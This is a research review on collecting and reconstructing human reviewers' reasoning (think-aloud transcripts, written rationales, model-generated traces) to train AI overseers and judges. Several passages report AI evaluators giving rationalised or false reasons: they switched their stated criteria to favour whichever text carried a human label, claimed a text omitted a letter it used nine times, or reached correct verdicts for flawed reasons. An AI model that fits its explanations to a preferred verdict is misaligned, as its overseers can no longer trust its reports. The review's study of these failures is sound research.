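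The models rarely answered "neutral", which probably explains much of this. Annotators gave that answer in 44% of the harmlessness comparisons, models without past cases in only 1% or 2%, and models with past cases in between 10% and 20%. An overseer with the same tendency would object or approve when the expert it was copying thought neither option was better.

The models learned something about individuals from the past cases. In the 20% to 23% of cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models gave that person's exact answer a little more than a third of the time. Predicting the majority's answer would have been wrong in all of these cases.

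#### Were the reports worth the time?

A judgment took just under a minute, and the log added no time because the software recorded it automatically. The spoken report took another four and a half to five minutes. Eight cases with reports therefore took an annotator about as long as 50 without.

He and colleagues never gave a model 50 verdicts, so they can't say which is the better use of the time. Accuracy hardly changed between four and eight past cases, which suggests a few more verdicts would not have helped much. But they only put cases into the models' instructions, and a model trained on thousands of verdicts might learn more. All four models are also well out of date.

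The experiment also doesn't show that the models learned the annotators' actual reasoning. He and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may partly be rationalisations. They did not run the control suggested earlier for written rationales, in which each report is attached to the wrong case.

More importantly for overseers, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the annotator's preference, and nobody checked whether that preference was sound. A model that better predicts how a reviewer will vote won't necessarily find more bugs, particularly if the reviewer often misses them.

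Readers can easily conclude too much from the result for logs. The models had to interpret raw events, such as mouse positions and scroll distances. He and colleagues think summaries, such as how often someone reread a passage, might work better. The models also already had the whole conversation and both replies, so these logs, unlike a log of the files a code reviewer opened, could not supply missing evidence.

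### Thousands of transcripts

Until recently, the labour of transcribing and labelling speech kept most think-aloud studies small. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A speech-to-text model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the player had tried, and a program checked the arithmetic.

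Two of the researchers each labelled 50 transcripts by hand, taking an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes for all 50. At that rate, all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled them in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the two researchers less than they agreed with each other, though current models may do better. Code review would be harder to label, because its steps are less uniform than sums and a program can't check most of them.

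The software reminded players to speak when it detected silence, but Wurgaft and colleagues still discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, nearly a fifth, because they contained nothing relevant to the game. Only 9% of the usable transcripts mentioned a subgoal, such as trying to make a 4 and a 6. Players may rarely have had subgoals, or may have had them without saying so.

A smaller group of 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. They solved 53% of the problems, while the people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same problems. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067), but the people thinking aloud were significantly slower, taking 125 seconds compared with 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking did not greatly change how people played.

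Finding people who reason well may now be harder than processing what they say. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 automatically transcribed traces from 236 people recruited online, who worked on problems that need no special expertise. Only 507 traces reached a correct answer. A low success rate may be fine for studying how people think, but a company training an overseer would want mostly traces from good reviewers.

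#### Choosing between explanations of the same decisions

In the earlier example with 1,024 possible review rules, recorded steps helped a learner reject rules that happened to give the right verdicts. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tried something similar with real people. Their 72 participants thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each participant, a language model wrote small programs that might explain the choices and kept improving the best-fitting one. It did this once using only the choices and again using both the choices and the transcripts.

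With the transcripts, the final program fitted better for about 60% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The program was also of a different type for 69.4% of participants. Some programs calculated a value for each gamble and took the difference, some combined the possible gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble before comparing them, and some applied a series of if-then rules.

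The 69.4% is hard to interpret without a baseline. The language model writes different programs each time it runs, so the type might often change even if it were given the same data twice. Xie and colleagues ran the search ten times for each participant under each condition and kept only the best result. They could have counted how often the type changed between those runs, but did not report this. They also measured fit on choices that had helped to select the programs, so the improvement may be smaller on new choices.

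Nobody knows how the participants actually decided. A better fit to their choices is some evidence that the transcripts pointed towards the right explanation, but a program can predict choices well and still work differently from the person. To test this on code review, researchers could infer a reviewer's rule from verdicts alone and again from verdicts with transcripts, then test both rules on changes where they predict different verdicts. For example, if the second caller of a changed function lacks a check, a reviewer who opens only the first caller will miss the problem.

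### Which reviews to record

Code review suits thinking aloud best. The 34 reviews that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues observed lasted 19 minutes on average and 75 at most. Meetings, the end of the working day and more urgent reviews interrupted some of them, but the researchers could join the parts afterwards. At that average length, the 20 full traces in the earlier example would take a little over six hours, and the reviewers would have spent most of that time on those reviews anyway. But the traces would be less complete than the theory assumes, because reviewers don't voice practised steps.

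Thirteen of the 34 reviews ended in a positive vote without any comments. An ordinary archive would contain only the 13 votes. These reviews took 73 minutes in total, and their recordings yielded 163 labelled segments, each about a paragraph long. The shortest approvals, which took a minute, yielded only two to four segments each. A learner might at least be able to tell from these transcripts which approvals followed a careful reading.

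Transcripts also include reasons that reviewers might not write down. In one review, a developer noted that the change's author had run the team's test framework for years and concluded there was no need to nag them about tests. Someone who knew only the verdict might think the developer had checked the tests.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to a public collection of transcripts. A privacy agreement with the company prevented Gullstrand Heander and colleagues from using automatic transcription, so Gullstrand Heander typed up every recording herself. They published only their labels, not the transcripts. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues released anonymised transcripts because the code was open source or the team had given permission. A public collection would therefore probably consist mostly of open-source reviews. It might contain too few cases where the reviewer had to look beyond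 the change, because bugs in open-source code are more often visible in the change itself.

Nobody can think aloud through a safety case assessment that lasts for months, and by the time of a report at the end, the assessors would long since have forgotten most of their early doubts. They could instead record themselves thinking aloud for an hour about a single inference, such as whether a reactor's two computer systems are independent. Much of this reasoning is slow and deliberate, so they should be able to voice it fairly well. Short sessions would miss how the assessors chose what to examine and how they weighed everything at the end, though brief spoken notes after each day's work might recover some of that. The transcripts would contain any confidential evidence the assessors discussed, so a regulator or AI company could use them internally but might have to redact them heavily before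 publication.

Triage cases are usually short enough to record whole. But experienced triagers see many similar cases, so their protocols may lack detail, and they can easily mix up cases when recalling them later. A report given right after each case should be more reliable than one given at the end of a shift. During a live attack, speaking could take time that the team doesn't have. The recordings may also describe working attacks, but a company could transcribe them on its own computers with the speech-to-text model that Wurgaft and colleagues used, which anyone can download.

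A company with limited time could start with the reports its triagers reject, because these usually have the least explanation. When someone reports that the payments assistant revealed another customer's balance, the triager might say aloud while closing the ticket, "That's our test account, so nobody's data leaked." This takes a few seconds and gives a reason that the closing code would not record.

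## Asking reviewers to write down their reasons

The triager who says "That's our test account, so nobody's data leaked" could type the same sentence into the ticket. That requires no recording or transcription, and colleagues can search the text later. But writing gives people time to tidy up their reasons, or to find better ones than they had when they decided.

A written rationale can take several forms, which suit different ways of training a model.

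| Form | What the money-transfer reviewer might store | Extra work | Common use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passage | The lines in the calling file that check the amount | A few selections | Extra examples with the passage removed |
| Free text | "The only caller rejects negative and oversized amounts" | A sentence or more | Text for the model to predict, or an answer key for marking its reasons |
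| Scores with evidence | Input checks: 4 out of 4, with a link to the caller | A score and a note for each criterion | Scores for the model to predict, or a filter on other data |
| Answers to questions | A reply to "What did you look for in that file?" | Interruptions, but only where a reason is missing | Background for the model to read before it predicts |

In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked people to label film reviews as positive or negative and to highlight the passages that justified each label. For every highlight, they made a copy of the review without that passage, and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. The classifier became significantly more accurate, although highlighting roughly doubled the time people spent on each review. For the money transfer, the equivalent copy would be the calling file with its check deleted. But the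 reviewer's decision also depends on there being no other caller, and the reviewer has no passage to highlight for that.

Reviewers can express their reasoning in free text. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which added written explanations to about 570,000 labeled pairs of sentences. Each label indicates whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that learned to produce both the label and an explanation got about 84% of labels right, no better than a similar model that learned only the labels.

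Scores on named criteria are easier to compare across reviews. Security triagers already answer the eight questions in CVSS, but they don't have to cite evidence for their answers. *SurveyReview* (2026) converts existing peer reviews of survey articles into scores for qualities such as structure and readability, each with a supporting reason. This takes no extra time from the reviewers, but it can't recover reasons they didn't write down.

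Picking a reason from a list takes even less effort. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare two simulated clips of an agent and can add coded safety reasons to their preference. The method combines the preference and the reasons into one number. A reward model, which scores behaviour, learns to predict that number but never receives the reasons separately.

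### When written reasons improve verdicts

Whether rationales help depends heavily on how a model learns from them. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models on Chinese-language tasks such as identifying a writer's stance or the topic of a text. Each example had a correct label and a rationale that another model wrote after seeing the label. They averaged the results over five tasks.

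| What the model learned to produce | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label or rationale, in separate examples | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| The same, with equal weight for each | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Shi and colleagues blame much of the damage on the way training averages the penalties. Suppose a label is one token long and its rationale is 99. If training averages over all 100 tokens, the label makes up only 1% of the total, so the model mostly learns to write rationales. The one method that consistently beat labels alone keeps two averages:

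$$L = \frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\ell(y_t) + \frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\ell(r_t)$$

Here $T_y$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the label and the rationale, and $\ell$ is the penalty for each token. The single label token now counts as much as the whole rationale.

Writing a rationale before answering also caused some errors. The researchers looked at 400 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model was right when it answered at once but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic.

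Even with the best method, the gain from rationales fell from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest. A model can often do these tasks by spotting a key phrase, so they are a poor guide to reviews that take several steps. Rationales helped more on tasks absent from training. On stance, for example, they raised the smallest model's score from 44.5 to 51.0 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 87.0 to 89.4.

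*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that used reasons written by people. The training data contained 60,000 pairs of chatbot replies, each with a verdict on which reply was better, and 12,000 of the pairs also had a person's critique. The researchers trained two models as judges and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
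|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitate the critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward correct verdicts | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward correct verdicts and agreement with the critiques | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reward correct verdicts and coverage of a checklist | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating the critiques made the smaller model worse. Rewarding agreement with them worked better, and training on 12,000 comparisons with critiques did about as well as training on 60,000 verdicts. But Li and colleagues did not train a model on only the verdicts from those 12,000 comparisons, so the critiques may not fully explain this result.

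The best method turned the critiques into checklists. A large model extracted the key points from each human critique, and a second model learned to write similar lists for comparisons that had no critique. A third model then compared the judge's own reasons with the list. If the judge covered $m$ points correctly, missed $u$ and got $e$ wrong, its reasons scored

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

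A judge that covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. It earns this score as a bonus only if its verdict is correct. When all its attempts at a comparison failed, the method showed it the checklist, but not the correct verdict, and let it try again.

The gain depended on extending the checklists to the other 48,000 comparisons. When Li and colleagues used the checklists only where a person had written a critique, Gemma averaged 67.4, the same as with verdicts alone.

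Most training for such judges still checks only the verdict, as *R-Align* (2026) points out, but a judge with only two replies to choose from can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Both models are now old, but a reviewer who can only approve or reject faces an equally narrow choice.

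Wang and colleagues also found that human critiques are a good reference for judging other critiques. In a small test with 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time on its own, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with a person's. Rewarding a judge for agreeing with human critiques then raised its average score over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons, so a correct verdict with unsupported reasons receives little reward. It reports gains of more than 7% on one benchmark.

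### Learning from experts' scores and evidence

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asks viewers of live streams why they like or dislike them. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes how the company trained an evaluator to separate useful answers from useless ones. Experts scored sample answers from 1 to 4 on six criteria, such as whether the answer was specific and whether the stream supported it. Where a score depended on the stream, they cited evidence from the video, speech or comments. They also gave each answer an overall score.

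Six specialist models each learned to produce the score and evidence for one criterion. A final model learned from the experts' reports how to reach the overall score. It doesn't average the six scores, because an answer with no basis in the stream is useless even if it is well written. So a score of 1 or 2 on any of four critical criteria limits the overall score to 2.

On new answers, an untrained small model's overall scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.58 points. The difference was 0.35 for a model that learned to give all the scores in one pass, 0.29 for the specialists, and 0.20 for the final model. The experts differed from each other by 0.12.

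It's hard to tell how much the cited evidence helped. The specialists learned from evidence as well as scores, while the one-pass model learned only from scores, but each specialist also handled only one criterion. Some of the last improvement may also come from the limit on the overall score. A code reviewer could use a similar limit, since tidy formatting should not make up for a missing check on the amount.

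### Asking when a reason is missing

*ClearFairy* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) began with recordings of six interface designers thinking aloud while they made a portfolio website. Two of the researchers then rated the reasons for 180 decisions. Thirty decisions had strong explanations, 108 had weak ones, and 42 had no real explanation. A strong explanation referred to the situation, drew on a principle or past experience, or compared alternatives on stated grounds. A weak one gave only a superficial reason or a personal preference.

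They built an assistant, ClearFairy, to fill these gaps as they arise. It runs inside the design program Figma, where it transcribes what the designer says, logs their actions and takes screenshots. Language models group this material into decisions and grade the reason for each. If the reason is weak or missing, ClearFairy places a question on the relevant part of the design, and the designer answers when it suits them. After a few answers, it also uses what the designer has said earlier to suggest reasons, and the designer can accept, extend or reject these.

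Twelve other designers worked for half an hour with ClearFairy and half an hour just thinking aloud. They gave strong explanations for 83% of their decisions with ClearFairy's questions and 14% without them. They recorded fewer decisions with ClearFairy, an average of 35 compared with 49, mainly because they spent less of the session recording. Even so, they explained about 29 decisions well per session with ClearFairy, compared with 7 without it. The workload they reported did not differ significantly.

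However, the software that decided when to ask also graded the answers. Its grades had matched the researchers' on about 80% of the earlier decisions. It checks only whether an explanation mentions the right kind of thing, not whether the explanation is true.

The suggested reasons are more doubtful. Designers accepted 61% of them unchanged, extended 24% and rejected 15%. The rejections show that designers did not approve everything, but agreeing with a suggested reason is weak evidence. Ericsson and Simon made the same point about questions that supply the answer.

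Son and colleagues also tested the recorded reasons as input to a language model that predicted each designer's next step. In 60 comparisons, designers preferred the prediction based on their past decisions and reasons 40 times, the one based on decisions without the clarified reasons 8 times, and the one based on neither 12 times. But they chose the step they thought they would take, which may differ from what they would actually do.

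A similar assistant for code review could notice that a reviewer opened the calling file and then approved the change without comment. It could then ask a question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "What did you look for in that file?"

### Reasons fitted to the verdict

A reviewer may give a clear and specific reason that had nothing to do with the decision. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports experiments, mostly from 2025, that show how easily this can happen. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in many styles, and had language models write their own versions in 30 of those styles. Evaluators saw the texts with either correct or swapped labels and chose the one that better matched each style.

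People chose the AI's version 48% of the time with correct labels and 62% of the time when the label said a human had written it. They gave no reasons, so the comparison of stated criteria covers only AI evaluators. Fourteen models judged the same texts under both sets of labels and explained each choice after making it, which gave 5,846 pairs of explanations.

The models changed their choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and their reasons changed to match. At least one criterion switched from supporting one text to supporting the other in 96% of the cases where the choice changed, but in only about 1% of the cases where it stayed the same. For instance, one model that saw the correct labels praised the phonetic spelling in the human version of a Cockney retelling for its commitment to the accent, while another that saw the labels swapped called that version "nearly incomprehensible".

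Models sometimes change their answers even when nothing else has, so the labels may not explain every reversal. But random changes would have gone in both directions, and between 85% and 97% of the reversals on each criterion favoured whichever text had the human label. The models reversed their arguments about whether a text followed the rules in 30% of cases, and their arguments about clarity in 9%.

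Some of the reasons were plainly false. One style bans the letter "e", but the AI version used it nine times. A model still chose that version and gave "effectively omitting the letter" as a reason.

An ordinary archive would contain only one explanation from each pair, and a reader would have little reason to doubt it. Nor would a reader have much reason to doubt the explanation from the code reviewer in the earlier example, who trusts the author but cites the caller's check.

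### Two checks on a rationale

Suppose the money-transfer reviewer approves the change and writes, "The payment form is the only caller, and it rejects amounts below a penny or above the balance." The company can check this in two ways.

First, the company can test whether the rationale alone is enough to reach the verdict by showing it to a colleague, hiding the verdict and asking whether they would approve the change. A phrase like "Looks fine to me" would let the colleague guess the verdict without knowing the reason for it, so the company should remove such phrases or ask the colleague to name the fact that makes the change safe. It should also use equal numbers of approvals and rejections, say 50 of each, so that guessing gets only about 50 right. A score of 90 out of 100 would mean that the rationales contain most of what a reviewer needs, and a score of 55 would mean that they contain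 very little.

A fitted reason can pass this check easily. The explanations in Haverals and Martin's experiment would probably pass it, because the criteria matched the choices closely.

Second, the company tests whether the verdict changes when the cited fact changes. It makes versions of the code with and without the caller's check, and shows each under the name of a trusted or an unknown author.

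| Version | Verdict if the check mattered | Verdict if trust in the author mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Check, trusted author | Approve | Approve |
| No check, trusted author | Reject | Approve |
| Check, unknown author | Approve | Reject |
| No check, unknown author | Reject | Reject |

Only the middle two versions separate the explanations. The original reviewer would probably remember the case, so the company would have to give the versions to different groups of reviewers. The result would then show what sways reviewers in general rather than what swayed this one. An AI reviewer is easier to test, because separate copies can each read one version with no memory of the others.

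An unchanged verdict doesn't always mean that the stated reason was false. If the database also refuses negative amounts, a careful reviewer could rightly approve the change without the caller's check. A reviewer might also approve the second version because they forgot to open the caller, which would be visible in a log.

DeYoung and colleagues built similar tests for highlighted passages into their 2020 benchmark, ERASER. They measured whether a model made the same prediction from the passage alone, and how much its confidence fell when they removed the passage.

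### Boilerplate, and how to ask for less

If a company refused to accept verdicts without a reason, reviewers in a hurry would probably type "tests pass, looks good" every time.

Even people hired to explain their answers sometimes give generic reasons. e-SNLI had to replace about 11% of its explanations because they were stock phrases, such as "the first sentence implies the second". Kuaishou kept only 9.8% of 1.9 million answers, although answering was voluntary and it paid viewers a small reward for good ones. About 24% of the reasons for disliking a stream passed its filter, but only 7% of the reasons for liking one did, partly because so many were generic praise. Code review may have the same problem, since it is easier to say what is wrong with a change than to explain why it is fine. Approvals are also the decisions that most often lack reasons in the archive.

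Models produce boilerplate too. Wang and colleagues' judge model used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques when training rewarded only its verdicts, and 4,436 when training also rewarded agreement with people's critiques. The judge trained only on verdicts relied more on words like "comprehensive" and "clear".

A filter for stock phrases may only teach reviewers to vary their wording. A better test would be whether a colleague can match a reason to its change. The company could show the colleague one change with two reasons, one of them from a different review. If the colleague can't tell which reason was written for the change, that reason is probably too generic to be worth keeping.

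Asking less often may also get better answers. Kuaishou tried sending its questions to between 1% and 20% of eligible viewers and settled on 5% as a baseline. It lowers that rate when fewer people respond, so if the response rate falls from its target of 12% to 6%, it asks 2.5%. Suppose a company does 10,000 code reviews a month and a useful reason takes three minutes to write. Explaining every review would take 500 hours, while explaining 5% would take 25. That may be enough to help, since Li and colleagues saw gains with critiques on 5% of their comparisons (3,000 of 60,000).

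The company should wait until after the verdict to pick, at random, which reviews to ask about, so that reviewers don't take extra care only over those. It should then ask for the reasons at once, before reviewers forget them. But reviewers who have already committed to a verdict may look for reasons to defend it.

Questions about hard cases should yield more information per answer. The company could ask when two reviewers disagree, when a model's prediction differs from the reviewer's verdict, or when someone opens several files and approves without comment. ClearFairy's rule of asking about every weak or missing explanation would save little time, because it would have led to questions about 150 of the first 180 decisions.

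A learner that sees reasons only for hard cases may misjudge ordinary ones, for example by expecting most changes to contain something suspicious. The company could therefore spend 20 of its 25 hours on hard cases and 5 on a random sample, and record why it chose each case so that its trainers can adjust for the difference. It could also let one answer cover a group of similar cases, so that a triager who closes 40 reports about the same test account would only have to explain the first.

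## Reconstructing the missing reasoning with a model

Even if the company collects written reasons for 5% of its new reviews, the other 95% and the approvals already in its archive will have none. A language model can cheaply write reasoning for all of them. But the reviewers had no part in writing it, so the company has to work out how much to trust it.

### Sixteen attempts at each rating

Zhang and colleagues, who described stored ratings as demonstrations with the thinking left out, tried to reconstruct that thinking with a model. They used people's ratings of short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. Where a dataset had several people's ratings of each item, they discarded items on which the raters disagreed widely and used the median rating for each remaining item. The method then has four steps.

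1. A large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, reads an item and the instructions the human raters had, but not their rating. It writes a reasoning trace that ends in a rating of its own.
2. The model does this 16 times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. A program discards every trace that ends in a different rating from the human one, and keeps the first of those that remain.
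4. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, learns to write the kept trace and then the rating.

One of these traces evaluates a story about a genie and a sudden storm. It describes the jumps between scenes as jarring and the surreal parts as possibly intriguing to some readers, and it ends with a score of 2 out of 5 for engagement.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the small model's ratings of new items with people's ratings, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is 1 if the model and the people put every pair of items in the same order, and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The traces in this table came from DeepSeek-R1.

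| What the model rated | Before training | Trained on ratings only | Trained on traces and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Consistency of news summaries | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.276 |
| Fluency of news summaries | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| Translations | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
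| Correctness of chatbot replies | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Ignoring ties, an average of 0.197 means the model put about 60% of pairs in the same order as people, and 0.281 means about 64%. The trained model was better, but still a poor substitute for a human rater. Traces from gpt-oss-120b worked about as well on average (0.280), while traces from GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, helped less (0.237).

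The trained model lost almost all of its ability to tell more engaging stories from less engaging ones. Its average squared error still fell, from 1.94 to 1.36, which can happen when a model learns to give most stories a middling rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect they had too few good examples for this task.

They conclude from the ratings-only column that the traces were essential. But they trained the ratings-only model on all the tasks together, and the trace models on one task at a time. The ratings-only model also had to answer at once, although its developers had built it to reason first. Either difference could account for some of the gap. They also never tested the large model's traces without first checking them against the human ratings, so the small model may have gained partly by learning to rate like a bigger one.

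Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, got the opposite result on contracts. Their model had to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. It was right 74.7% of the time with no training, 79.7% after training on traces that matched the verdicts, and 89.6% after training on verdicts alone. They trained each version once, on one dataset, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The dataset also asks about the same 17 statements for every contract, which may make verdicts unusually informative. A program given only the statement, without the contract, gets 65.9% right. Code changes don't come with a fixed list of questions, so verdicts alone may teach a code reviewer less.

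### Rewriting the instructions

Zhang and colleagues also used the traces to improve the instructions given to raters, which helps with models that a company can't retrain. The original instructions for story complexity describe a 4 as "mostly complex with minor areas lacking depth" and add little else. A model read 10 traces for each point on the scale and wrote a step-by-step procedure based on what they had in common. It then extracted short criticisms from 50 traces for each point. Software grouped similar criticisms, and a model used the most typical ones to write a fuller description of each rating. Under the new instructions, the rater first identifies the characters, events and themes, then judges whether the story develops and connects them.

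With the new instructions, the average correlation between people's ratings and those of four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, rose from 0.316 to 0.361. The correlation rose on all eight tasks, even story engagement, though only three of the increases were statistically significant. The models also agreed more with each other. For example, people gave one story a 2 for complexity. Claude had originally given it a 1 and DeepSeek a 3, but with the new instructions both gave it a 2.

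In a further test on three of the tasks, the model that wrote the reasoning was given the human rating and had to justify it. Instructions based on these justifications also beat the original instructions on all three tasks. They did slightly better than instructions based on ordinary traces on one task and worse on the other two. Since reasons written to fit a known rating also improved the instructions, such improvement doesn't prove that the traces resemble the raters' thinking.

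Still, instructions have a practical advantage over thousands of traces because people can read them. A company could show its reviewers a line such as "open every caller before approving" and ask whether it is good advice. Someone should read the instructions before use, because they can contain errors. The complete example that Zhang and colleagues print has a scale for complexity but tells the rater to judge "solely based on the Engagement criterion".

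### How little a matching verdict proves

The method assumes that a trace that reaches the human's rating is more likely to resemble the human's reasoning. That is true, but the evidence is weak. Suppose a model ignored the story and picked a rating from 1 to 5 at random. The chance that at least one of its 16 attempts would match the human rating is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{16} \approx 0.97.$$

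If a model guesses randomly between "approve" and "reject" 16 times, all 16 guesses will differ from the reviewer's verdict in only about one in 65,000 reviews. Getting a trace that matches the verdict for nearly every item in the archive is therefore not evidence that the model understands the work.

Real models often repeat their mistakes rather than guess at random. In one stage of Nayakanti and colleagues' study, a large model made eight more attempts at each of 1,283 questions it had got wrong. It reached the recorded verdict at least once on only 19% of them, while eight random guesses among the three answers would have done so on 96%.

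A matching verdict is stronger evidence that a trace follows the reviewer's reasoning when there are more possible verdicts. Suppose a fifth of a model's traces follow the reviewer's actual reasoning and always reach the reviewer's verdict, while the rest approve or reject at random. Of 100 traces, the 20 that follow the reasoning will match, and so will about 40 of the other 80, so only a third of the matching traces follow the reviewer's reasoning. With a five-point rating, only about 16 of the other 80 would match, and the share would rise to 56%. Drawing more traces gives more reviews at least one match, but it doesn't raise the share of matching traces that follow the reviewer's reasoning.

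The contract study provides a direct check because its dataset records which passages human annotators marked as support for each verdict. Nayakanti and colleagues hid these passages until the end. The first trace to match the verdict cited at least one marked passage 83% of the time. When they instead preferred traces whose quotations appeared in the contract, the figure rose to 90%. This is encouraging, but the model had the whole contract, and a trace can cite the right clause and still misread it.

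Reasons are harder to match than passages. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* breaks human judges' explanations into separate points and counts how many of them a model gives when it judges the same pair of chatbot replies. The best of 19 models gave only about 40%. In one pair, the replies were advertising slogans with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second set, partly because the first broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second set, but gave none of the expert's four reasons. It praised the emoji and credited the reply for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, without counting the characters. The larger o3 reached the same verdict and gave three of the four reasons. A filter that checks only whether the model's verdict matches the expert's would have kept both explanations.

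Some of the missing 60% may be harmless, since a judge can have good reasons that the expert didn't list. But a reviewer trained on o3-mini's explanation would learn to trust labels. Every AI reviewer in the code-review benchmark made that mistake when it accepted a faulty condition because a comment described it as correct.

Better performance after training does not show that the traces are right either, since irrelevant traces can help as much. In the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics*, a small model trained only on routes solved 10.0% of new mazes. Adding the steps of a correct search raised this to 79.9%, and adding steps from unrelated mazes raised it to 83.3%. These models had no earlier training on language, so the result may not carry over fully to reviewers. But Zhang and colleagues call their traces "high-fidelity proxies" for human reasoning based on better ratings. They acknowledge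 elsewhere that they did not test whether the traces are valid, and they also did not try attaching the traces to the wrong items.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

A model can infer more from a longer record. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of its writer's thinking. They had GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web pages and write the missing background and reasoning behind each passage of about eight sentences, which they call latent thoughts. For example, one page includes an instruction to shift the data so that its average is zero, and the latent thought explains how skipping this step would distort the next calculation.

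They then trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, and tested it on competition problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K).

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated many times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| A much larger set of pages, each seen once | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the original pages with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
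| Latent thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

These are large gains from the same pages, but GPT-4o-mini had learned far more mathematics than the small model, and its thoughts contained some of it. The last row, where the thoughts no longer accompany the right passages, gives a rough idea of how much this contributed. Those thoughts still brought most of the benefit on MATH, but keeping each thought with its passage mattered much more on GSM8K.

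In a later experiment, GPT-4o-mini supplied only a small starting set, and the small model wrote the rest of the thoughts itself. Its performance improved over at least three rounds of writing thoughts and retraining on them. For each passage $x$, it wrote four candidate thoughts and chose one at random, with the chance of choosing thought $z$ proportional to

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{q(z \mid x)}.$$

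Here $p(z)$ is how plausible the thought is before the passage appears, and $p(x \mid z)$ is how well the thought predicts the passage. Dividing by $q(z \mid x)$, the probability that the model writes this thought after reading the passage, stops the model from favouring thoughts just because it is likely to write them.

This is a finer test than checking whether a trace ends in the right rating, because a useful thought has to make a whole passage more predictable. It would work much better on a detailed review comment or a page of a safety assessment than on a silent approval, where "approved" is the only word to predict. Even then, a thought that helps predict the text may not be what the writer was thinking. Ruan and colleagues measured how well their model did mathematics and predicted text, but they had no record of the writers' thoughts to compare with the model's.

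### Guesses compared with recorded thoughts

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such a record in *ThoughtTrace*. They had 1,058 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks and privately note why they sent a message or what they thought of a reply. The version of the dataset presented at the ICML conference contains 10,556 of these thoughts.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 were asked to infer people's thoughts from the conversations in a slightly smaller version of the dataset. A language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the person had written. The guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap.

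The models' inferences were usually sensible but wrong. One person asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, and then whether "it" was a must for a rider's licence. GPT-5.4 inferred that they wanted to know if the licence test covers the switches, but they were worried about being arrested and about the safety of learning alone. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested a meal to prepare before the gym, and the person replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that they were partly dissatisfied, but the person had called the answer "really good" in their note.

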